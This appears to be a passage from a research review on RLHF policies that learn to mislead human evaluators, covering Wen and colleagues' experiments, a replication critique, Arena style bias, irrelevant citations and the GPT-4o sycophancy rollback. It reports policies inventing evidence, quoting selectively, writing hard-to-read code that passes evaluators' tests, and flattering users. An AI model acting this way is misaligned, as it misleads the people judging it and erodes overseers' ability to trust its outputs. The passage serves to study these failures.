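
For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 people through Upwork, a freelancing site, and kept 35 after a trial round of ten arguments each. They dropped people with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued. All the evaluators were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. For the programming task, the researchers hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10. All had experience with Python.

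Evaluators on the reading task saw the question, both options, the model's argument and the passage, and had three minutes to decide. A person reading about 250 words a minute could read only around a fifth of an average passage in that time. The programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators on both tasks didn't know which policy had produced an output and never judged the same question twice.

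A correct verdict on the reading task earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. The programmers' pay also depended on how confident they said they were:

| Stated confidence | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

This pay scheme rewarded overconfidence. A programmer who was 60% sure could expect $5.80 for claiming certainty and $3.20 for admitting some doubt. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" verdicts, and they warn against treating the confidence ratings as probabilities. But the same rates applied to both policies, so the pay scheme is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

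### More approval without more correct answers

The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and counted an output as approved when the evaluator's confidence in it was above 50%. In all three settings, approval rose but correctness barely improved.

| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programs, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
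| Human verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 76% | 71% | 90% |
| p-value for the rise in evaluators' error rates | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

Evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time when judging answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward model. That is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, even though they had the passage in front of them.

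The false positive rates cover only questions that both policies got wrong. Each question has two options, so both policies argued for the same wrong answer. The increases of 23.5 and 24.1 points on the reading task therefore come from the arguments, not from differences in question difficulty. The sampling method implies about 100 such questions per setting, which gives each rate a standard error of roughly five points, so increases this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

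The control is weaker for programs because two wrong programs can be wrong to different degrees. One might fail a single test out of 34 while the other fails most of them, and a reviewer who accepts the first has made a smaller mistake.

A rough calculation suggests that training made it harder for evaluators to tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than simply making them more trusting. Accepting more answers raises the approval rate, but the error rate rises if the extra answers are wrong and falls if they are right. If about half the answers were right both before and after training, the figures for the general reward model imply that acceptance rose by about 17 percentage points for wrong answers and only about 2 for right ones, while those for the task-specific model imply that it rose by about 22 points for wrong answers and fell by about 10 for right ones.

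The evaluators didn't put in less effort, either. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both policies. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness and had people judge them on 160 of the 250 questions. These policies gave correct outputs more often, and people's false positive rate rose much less than after training on the imperfect scores. The programmers' confidence also came to match their accuracy more closely.

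The control is more convincing for the programming task than for the reading task. On the reading task, the correctness reward depended only on the chosen option, which gave the policy no incentive to improve its arguments. Evaluators generally found the arguments unconvincing and often chose "unsure". The control therefore removed both the reward model's errors and the pressure to argue well, so either change could explain the difference. Another useful control would reward arguments that careful judges consider good when given the whole passage and plenty of time.

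The study shows that people accepted more wrong outputs, but not what share of the training score's new errors they also made. Calculating that share, the transfer ratio, would require false positive rates for the reward models and the programming rule, which the study does not report.

### How the wrong outputs got past people

On the reading task, RLHF made the policy's arguments more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Before training, one argument began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, and an evaluator noticed. After training, the arguments usually defended the same option throughout. They also quoted real fragments of the passage selectively, so evaluators could not catch the mistake just by checking that a quotation was genuine.

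In another case, the trained policy argued that certain academic journals followed one open-access model because they let authors pay for publication. Each sentence appeared to follow from the one before, and the evaluator thought the logic was reasonable, but one step was a fallacy. The starting policy had argued for the same answer with a cruder error, which people caught.

The trained programs often passed every test that an evaluator wrote, typically three to five, whereas wrong programs from the starting policy usually failed the first. Evaluators wrote these tests during the evaluation, so the policy had done more than memorize the two tests that determined its reward. It had learned to write programs that handle the kind of simple input people tend to try.

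Programs that passed the evaluator's tests were not always closer to correct than programs that did not. In one example, the trained policy's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, while the starting policy's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which divide a program into named parts, and more tangled branches and loops. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. The trained policy made fewer of the mistakes people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

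Evaluators were fully confident in more wrong arguments after the model's training. For programs, the increase was mostly in verdicts given at 75% confidence, perhaps because the evaluators knew the problems were hard.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. On the RLHF policy, the probe did little better than guessing. So a detector that works on deliberately built deception may miss errors that a policy learns from its reward. The result doesn't show that the RLHF policy intended to deceive people.

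### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this study. When they reran the reading experiment with the original code, their trained policies gave the same letter almost every time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting policy supplied with the code already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

While looking for the cause, Chandna and colleagues found that the training code cut each story off after about 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Llama-2 accepts up to 4,096 tokens, so its limit explains only part of the cut. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that about 86% to 88% lacked enough information to settle the questions. The policy therefore had little chance of finding the right answer and could raise its score mainly by arguing more persuasively.

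The reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story, so they could not check a quotation or a claim about the plot. A table of training data in the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the story. It also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and made several changes at once. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama-2-7B with the newer Llama-3.1-8B, and had the policy reason before choosing an answer. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt. The new prompts labeled which quotations matched the story word for word, which makes invented quotations much easier to penalize.

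With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

To separate the effects, Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation that kept the new model and prompts but went back to giving the policy short stories and the reward model no story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories caused most of the improvement. But reward hacking, which they defined as accuracy falling while the reward rises, no longer occurred. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have made that difference, and they did not test the two separately. Each run took eight Nvidia A100 processors about three days, and their academic computing budget was tight.

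Chandna and colleagues found milder problems in the programming experiment. The code cut off roughly 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit could encourage dense code, which is harder for people to check. They thought these problems might explain part of the programming result, but said they would be somewhat surprised if the problems explained most of it.

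### The original team's reply

The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They described the experiment as a "model organism", a system built to have a problem so that researchers can study it. They had not prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or written a reward for deception. They also pointed out that the reward models' flaws were quite different from those of the human evaluators, so they regarded the deception of the evaluators as unintended.

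They defended withholding the story by arguing that people with limited time can't check a long article either. They also defended shortening the inputs, saying that truncation is common in popular training software and that companies with fewer resources than the leading laboratories may face the same limits.

The argument about limited time has some merit, since the evaluators could read only a fraction of the passage in three minutes. But unlike the reward model, they could still look up a quotation. Chandna and colleagues add that judges in the earlier debate research, which the team cited as precedent, had other help, including a tool for verifying quotations.

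The defense of truncation is weaker. A developer who noticed that most questions had become unanswerable would normally fix the problem, even if cutting long inputs is common. The paper also called its setup a "standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasted it with studies that induce misleading behavior on purpose, so many readers would have expected a broader experiment than the one the reply describes.

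### What the criticism changes

The dispute is mostly about whether ordinary RLHF produces misleading exploits. In the reading experiment, training without the stories gave the policy little chance to be right and no penalty for inventing evidence. The reading results are therefore weak evidence about how often a well-run training process would teach a policy to mislead people. The programming results are somewhat better evidence, but they depend on a reward that checked only two easy tests.

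Whether an exploit fools people is a separate question from why the policy learned it. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and nothing they found suggests that the original team miscounted the evaluators' mistakes. The evaluators judged real outputs without knowing which policy had written them, and the original team checked their judgments against known answers. People believed wrong answers more often when the policy argued persuasively for them, whatever caused it to do so.

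Evaluators had the story that the reward models lacked, which strengthens one part of this result. If the exploits depended entirely on the reward models' ignorance, evaluators who could check the story should have rejected them, but the exploits still worked. In the digit experiments, surrogates that were much less accurate than their targets also produced successful attacks.

However, the missing story probably also affected which exploits the policy learned. A reward model that can't check facts has to score an argument by how plausible it sounds, and a person with three minutes for a long passage has to do much the same. Training may therefore have favored exploits that were unusually likely to fool people too. A reward model with the full story would penalize some of them, and the policy might then learn either other plausible mistakes or meaningless quirks that people would notice.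 So the rise of about 24 points is an estimate for one kind of exploit and may not apply to RLHF in general.

The repaired experiment does not show that the problem went away. Its definition of reward hacking required accuracy to fall, but a policy can become more misleading while its accuracy stays level, as the original paper reported. A policy's accuracy can also rise while its wrong answers become more persuasive. At 72% accuracy, 28% of answers are wrong, and nobody has measured how many of those wrong answers people would accept.

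The original acceptance rates suggest what might happen. A policy with 49% accuracy gives 51 wrong answers in 100, and if people accept 46.7% of those, they are misled about 24 times. If training reduces the wrong answers to 28 but raises acceptance to 70.2%, they are misled about 20 times. People would be misled less often overall, but each remaining mistake would be harder to catch, which a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss.

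### Remaining confounds

The researchers tested different people from those who supplied the training labels. The general reward model was trained on labels from Chatbot Arena users, and the task-specific one on labels from Khan and colleagues' judges. The exploits' transfer to a new group suggests that they did not depend on the tastes of a few individuals. But neither reward model was strictly a surrogate for the evaluators, and the study doesn't show whether exploits would transfer better or worse to the people who gave the labels.

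It is also unclear whether the exploits came from the human labels. The general reward model learned from Arena users' ordinary votes on chatbot answers, then scored arguments about stories it had no access to. It might have rewarded quotations and confident reasoning because Arena users like them, or because of associations from pretraining. Either could produce arguments that convince people, but researchers could tell them apart with controlled pairs like those used for length and jargon.

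The time limits probably increased the effect, though the study can't show by how much. Three minutes is short for a long passage, and some of the persuasive arguments wouldn't have convinced evaluators who had time to check them. But the evaluators had relevant experience, practice with the interface and a financial reason to be right. Many people who rate chatbot answers have none of these. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test people with different levels of skill.

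The policies were small even for 2024. A more capable policy would answer more questions correctly, which would let it earn high scores without misleading raters, but it could also write better arguments for its wrong answers. The jump in accuracy with Llama-3.1 and full stories shows only the first effect. The programming result also rests on just ten evaluators, and its p-value of 0.049 is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

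### Later tests with people

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the full comparison, in which human evaluators judge wrong outputs from before and after training against a well-informed reward model. Several experiments approximate parts of it.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studied chatbots that advise people on purchases, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, only the chatbot could see a table of each product's features. The researchers trained Llama models on feedback from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, playing the customer. They scored the customer's real benefit as −1 for a product that failed to meet the stated requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

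When the simulated customer rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training raised satisfaction but reduced the real benefit to below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. When the customer rated the chatbot after learning how the purchase had turned out, training raised both satisfaction and real benefit.

Liang and colleagues tested their policies on people in an online study. Participants made better choices and were more satisfied with the policies trained on delayed ratings than with those trained on immediate ones. This supports the idea that training on hasty approval can harm users. But the labels came from a language model, and the customers couldn't check false claims about a product. Wen and colleagues set a harder test, because their evaluators could look for the evidence themselves. Liang and colleagues also compared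 people's results only between the two training methods, so their study doesn't show how much either method changed people's error rate from the starting policy.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports higher approval alongside more misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating. On questions about politics, weasel words increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by about 6.1%, with smaller increases in unverified claims and in paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. These figures measure what the policies wrote and how evaluators rated it, but not how often people believed something false.

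Newer research on reward models tends to use people to check whether an AI judge's preferences are reasonable. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), for instance, two of the researchers compared 200 of a trained policy's responses with reference responses. One preferred the policy's response in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from the AI judge, GPT-5-nano. This agreement makes the judge look more trustworthy as a measure of preference, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake that both the judge and the people had missed.

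The clearest additional evidence that exploits can pass from a model to people comes from *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper on an OpenAI experiment that deliberately rewarded deception. The researchers trained a small verifier to recognize correct solutions to grade-school math problems, then trained a larger model, the prover, to play two roles. It earned reward in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. They repeated this over several rounds, retraining the verifier each time on solutions from earlier provers.

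As training went on, people with limited time became worse at judging the sneaky solutions and better at judging the helpful ones. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised by how well difficulty for a small model carried over to people. The verifier had learned from correct answers rather than human preferences, so it couldn't have inherited these people's errors through their labels. Some mistakes are apparently hard for both people and small models to spot, so an exploit can fool both even when the model hasn't learned raters' biases.

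The experiment is weak evidence of how often RLHF would find such mistakes by accident, because the researchers rewarded the sneaky prover only for wrong answers. It does show why a control trained on correctness needs care. When they rewarded the prover only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to evaluate, whereas the programmers in Wen and colleagues' control became better calibrated. Training can evidently make people's judgments worse without exploiting a reward model, if it produces reasoning they can't follow.

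## Whether trained style wins votes from real users

Wen and colleagues hired people to judge answers to questions the researchers had chosen. Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, keeps a large public record of what ordinary users prefer when they ask their own questions. In *Chatbot Arena*, the site's makers, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, reported over 1.5 million votes on more than 100 models.

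### From anonymous votes to a rating

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, and two models answer side by side with their names hidden. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the names. Arena calls each comparison a battle.

Arena computes its ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models, but it estimates a strength for each language model rather than for each output. A simple average of wins would overrate a language model that happened to face weak opponents, and the fitted strengths correct for this. Arena reports them on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so a language model with a 100-point lead over another wins 64% of the votes between them.

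Like a reward model's score, this rating measures preference rather than truth, so a model that writes long, tidy answers can get a higher rating if voters like them.

### Adding style to the regression

In August 2024 the research group that ran the site tried to measure this effect. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four features of the answers to the regression: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

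$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_s \gamma_s z_s\right)}}$$

Here β is a model's strength, z_s is the difference between the two answers in feature s, and γ_s is the effect of that difference on votes. The regression estimates all the β and γ values together. To get z_s, LMSYS first computes a relative difference,

$$d_s = \frac{a_s-b_s}{a_s+b_s}$$

where a_s and b_s are the amounts of feature s in the answers of A and B.

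The division makes the difference proportional. A 40-token answer against a 20-token one gives 0.33, while 520 tokens against 500 gives only 0.02. Normalizing d_s then gives z_s, which puts the features on a common scale so their coefficients can be compared.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
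| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Suppose model A wins 64% of its votes against model B, a lead of 100 points, and its answers are one unit longer on the normalized scale but have the same formatting. The length coefficient of 0.249 equals 43 points, so style control attributes 43 points of the lead to length and the other 57 to the model itself. If the answers were equally long, A would win about 58% of votes. The regression estimates the effect of length from many battles in which the length difference varies, since two models alone could not provide this estimate if one always wrote more.

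Some models changed rank a lot when LMSYS controlled for all four features. The table shows their ranks before and after, both for all prompts and for a category of harder prompts.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
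| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model, and its high ranking had surprised many people. The Interconnects newsletter post *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* looked at its battles against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and pointed to GPT-4o-mini's use of lists and line breaks, but also to Claude's refusal of slightly too many requests. A vote against a refusal has little to do with style, and the four features do not capture it.

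People disliked padding in the controlled pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, but length has a positive coefficient here, probably because longer answers on Arena usually contain more information. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Style control would then remove credit for a real improvement. It can also leave some of style's effect in place, because its four features don't include a confident tone or a flattering opening.

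Lists show the opposite pattern, with a strong preference in the controlled pairs but a small coefficient in the Arena regression. Controlling for length reduces that coefficient from 0.111 to 0.031, because long answers tend to have more lists. The measures also differ, since the regression counts lists while the controlled pairs compared more structured answers with less structured ones.

The site's operators, who later took the name LMArena, extended the method in 2025 because newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for the number of emojis and for sentiment, measured on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. LMArena planned to apply this adjustment to every leaderboard category, but warned that positive language may simply be correlated with good answers.

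Arena's website still explains the method with a copy of the 2024 post, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang's *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. But the 2024 coefficients are a poor guide to the 2026 leaderboard because they depend on which models were competing. If every leading model now writes long, well-formatted answers, formatting will decide fewer votes even if voters' tastes have not changed.

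### Nine reward models put to a vote

Style control was applied to models that companies had trained in different ways, so it can't isolate the effect of the reward model. Doing that requires training policies that differ only in their reward model and having users vote on them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this with nine reward models and remains the strongest field test of the question.

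The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from Arena users. The model generated 16 answers to each prompt, and each reward model scored all 16. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer became the "chosen" answer in a comparison with another of the 16, which the researchers picked by drawing ranks at random. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train one policy on each reward model's comparisons.

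For six days in September 2024, Arena users voted on the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes, about 2,000 per model. The median user voted only once, so these voters had little chance to learn a policy's habits.

The table gives each policy's Arena score and its gain over the starting model, which scored 1178. In the last column, both scores are adjusted for length and formatting.

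| Reward model | Score | Gain | Gain with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 | +38 | +32 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | +31 | +26 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | +26 | +24 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | +22 | +20 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | +11 | +8 |
| Skywork 8B | 1176 | −2 | −6 |
| Skywork 27B | 1173 | −5 | −7 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | −5 | −7 |
| Nemotron 340B | 1172 | −6 | −7 |

Each score has a 95% interval of roughly ten points either way, so four policies clearly gained approval and none clearly lost it. The best policy would win about 55% of votes against the starting model. It closed three quarters of the gap to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model that scored 1228.

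Length and formatting account for only two to six points of the four clear gains, so these policies did not win votes mainly by writing longer answers with more lists. The remaining points could come from better content or from a more persuasive manner that style control does not measure. Frick and colleagues did not check whether the answers that users voted on were correct, so their experiment does not show which explanation is right.

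The absence of clear losses is also weaker evidence against artifacts than it seems. In this form of DPO, the reward models judged only answers that the starting model had already written, so they never scored the stranger outputs that the policy might have found during reinforcement learning. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO, which scores new outputs during training, could cause more over-optimization.

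### What predicted the votes

The researchers also ran two sets of tests on the reward models. The first used 16,038 earlier Arena votes and measured, among other things, how often a reward model scored the user's chosen answer higher. The second used questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and measured how well the reward models separated right answers from wrong ones.

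A reward model's agreement with individual votes best predicted how much users would like the trained policy. Even the best reward model, Athene 70B, agreed with only 66.6% of the earlier votes. How accurately a reward model ranked the 20 language models in those votes was almost no help in predicting how much users would like the policy. Scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, were negatively correlated with the outcome among these top reward models.

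A reward model's accuracy at picking correct answers predicted the trained policy's score less well than its agreement with users did. For example, the 20B InternLM2 model chose the right answer over a wrong one slightly more often than the 7B version (63% against 60%), but the policy trained on the 20B model's choices finished 31 points lower.

Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation that peaked at 0.80. They attribute this to training, which can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. That fits the account of exploits as errors that the reward model makes and people don't, since a policy that exploits such errors should lose votes.

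These correlations are based on only nine policies. With so few, the paper's overall correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared more than 70 combinations of test and measure, so the highest correlation will look stronger than it is. The earlier and final votes both came from Arena, so the comparison favors reward models suited to that site's users. Frick had also worked on the Athene models, but voters couldn't see the models' names, which protected the votes from favoritism.

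If accuracy matters most while outputs remain ordinary, as they did in this experiment, the result can be reconciled with the finding by Kim and colleagues that benchmark accuracy predicts little about policies optimized against a reward model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that accuracy is too coarse a measure because it counts every departure from the true reward as harmful, although different errors affect training in different ways. Two equally accurate reward models could therefore produce policies that users like to very different degrees.

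When the researchers repeated the analysis with style-controlled scores, agreement with users' votes became a slightly worse predictor, while the correctness tests predicted as well as before. This suggests that reward models predict votes well probably in part because they capture users' taste in style. However, the change was small, and nine policies are too few to tell whether it was more than chance.

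### Llama 4 Maverick and the private tests

Developers can also tune a model for the leaderboard. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it reported an Arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the version people could download.

The experimental version ranked second. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of its battles, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A few days later, the downloadable version was on the leaderboard in 32nd place.

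Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labeled this one as experimental. Meta said it tried out many versions. LMArena later changed its policy.

With style control, the experimental version fell from second to fifth place, so length and formatting explain only a small part of the gap to 32nd. Emojis and a warmer tone might explain more, and the experimental version may also have given better answers. The Decoder notes that neighboring models often have nearly equal scores, so the ranks also exaggerate the difference.

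Only the released version has a ranking that doesn't depend on votes. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at the time of release on an index built from benchmark results. Without the same results for the experimental version, we can't tell whether Meta's tuning made the model more accurate, less accurate or only more appealing. These accounts also don't describe the training, so we can't conclude from this episode that exploits that worked on a reward model also worked on voters.

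A company may put a lot of effort into pleasing the users who vote on a leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million battles and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before the Llama 4 release. An undisclosed policy let a few companies test many variants and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

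Choosing the best of many scores raises a rating even if no voter is fooled. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of about five points, as in Frick and colleagues' experiment. The highest score will on average be about ten points too high by luck alone.

If the variants really differ in how much they please voters, choosing the highest-scoring one is a form of best-of-n that selects among whole models instead of single outputs and uses people instead of a reward model as the judge. Unlike an exploit found by searching only against a surrogate, one found this way does not need to transfer to people, because the developer has already selected it for its effect on them.

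Companies also receive data from the battles their models take part in. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

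Singh and colleagues interpret this result as overfitting to Arena rather than a gain in general quality. Part of the gain could be ordinary learning, because practice on the questions users ask should help a model answer them. An AI judge normally grades ArenaHard, so the result is not direct evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time.

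### Citations that don't support the claim

Lists and emojis may please readers without misleading them, but a citation misleads them if its source doesn't support the claim. In March 2025, Arena added a separate mode for models that search the web. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used it to test whether voters reward such citations.

In seven weeks the researchers collected 12,652 votes on 13 models. No company saw the data early or had private variants in the test. The researchers added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry regression, as in style control. Longer answers did better (coefficient 0.334), and so did answers with more citations (0.209).

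For about 800 conversations, they went further:

1. A language model split each answer into claims and paired every claim with its citation.
2. The researchers retrieved the text of the cited web page.
3. A language model labeled the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it.
4. The researchers counted the three kinds of citation in each answer and added the counts to the regression.

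The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. All else equal, a response with one more unit of either kind would be expected to win about 57% of votes. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones, and suggest that the mere presence of a citation may sway people.

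Users would have to open and read the cited page to catch some of the irrelevant citations. The researchers found that these included sources on loosely related topics, made-up connections between source and claim, and inferences that departed slightly from the source.

The analysis is correlational, as its authors stress. An answer that makes more claims tends to have more citations of every kind, and users may have been voting for the extra claims. A claim can also be true when its citation is irrelevant. The study therefore shows that unsupported citations correlate with more votes, but it doesn't show that they led voters to accept more falsehoods.

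Still, the regression points to a weakness that a reward model could easily inherit. Miroyan and colleagues suggest using their data to build automatic evaluations, possibly with reward models trained to approximate the votes. If such a model learned this pattern, it would reward a policy almost as much for an irrelevant citation as for a relevant one. Irrelevant citations are much easier to produce, since the policy needs no source that supports the claim. The researchers propose combining the votes with objective measures, such as whether citations match claims, which would remove much of the incentive to add irrelevant ones.

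Other results suggest that users do respond to content. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro competed with and without web search in Arena's ordinary chat mode, with citations hidden. Users preferred the version with search on factual lookups (p = 0.012), although the two versions did about equally well overall. Since users could not see citations, better information was a likely reason for the preference.

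### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The closest thing to a natural experiment on trained style comes from ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

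OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful. But user feedback can favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

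The tests before launch mostly looked good. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. Based on thumbs ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use, the users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before release, reported that the update's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favorable numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

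By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) that night and began a full rollback to the earlier version on Monday.

OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. Behavioral problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even when A/B tests look good. The company added sycophancy tests to its launch process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. It had also promised in its first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to refine its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

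Of the cases from ordinary use, this one most resembles an exploit that transfers from a reward model to people. The labels came from users, training rewarded what those labels favored, and a sample of users then approved of the result. Some model presumably predicted users' ratings during training, since people can't rate every answer, but OpenAI does not describe one. The outcome fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one.

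The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the error because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings as the training. A policy that had learned to earn a thumbs-up would pass. The expert testers used a different standard, and they talked with the model enough to notice a pattern that a user rating one answer might miss.

OpenAI published no figures for any of this, so the size of the effect is unknown. The thumbs signal may have been only part of the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed.

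### When a vote for style is a mistake

Many users may simply like clear formatting, and a developer who provides it is serving them. Chiang and colleagues, who made Arena, take a similar view in principle, describing human satisfaction as the "ultimate end-to-end metric" for language models. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and a friendly tone can make a conversation more pleasant. Researchers who called such votes errors would be replacing users' taste with their own.

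The objection is strongest where no independent standard of quality exists. Only 19.3% of the prompts in Search Arena were simple factual lookups, and someone who asks for a speech draft or a restaurant recommendation often knows best what they wanted. Users' preference for length also looks partly sensible. People seem to want more text when a question needs it, since the coefficient for length on factual lookups (0.156) was less than half the coefficient for all prompts.

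It is much weaker for irrelevant citations and sycophancy. A reader gains nothing from an irrelevant source and may trust the claim more than the evidence warrants. Someone may enjoy hearing a chatbot support their impulsive plan and be worse off for following through with it.

A vote won by style is a transferred exploit only if the voter chose the worse answer. To show this, a study needs an independent measure of the quality of the same answers that people judged. To attribute such votes to training against a reward model, it must also compare policies before and after that training. Every study of real users lacks the quality measure, the comparison, or both.

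| Evidence | Compares trained policies? | Who approved? | Independent check on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style control | No | Arena users | None |
| Frick and colleagues | Yes | Arena users | None on the answers users saw |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Tuned and released versions | Arena users | None for the tuned version |
| Search Arena | No | Arena users | Whether sources supported claims |
| GPT-4o update | Old and new versions | ChatGPT users in a small test | OpenAI's own judgment of behavior |

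Wen and colleagues had both the comparison and the check, but their evaluators were hired and worked against the clock.

An experiment outside the leaderboards shows that style can outweigh accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji created answers with deliberate flaws and asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare them. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, these ratings show a failure of judgment rather than a harmless preference. However, the experiment did not involve a policy trained to exploit this weakness, and the participants were annotators rather than users with their own questions.

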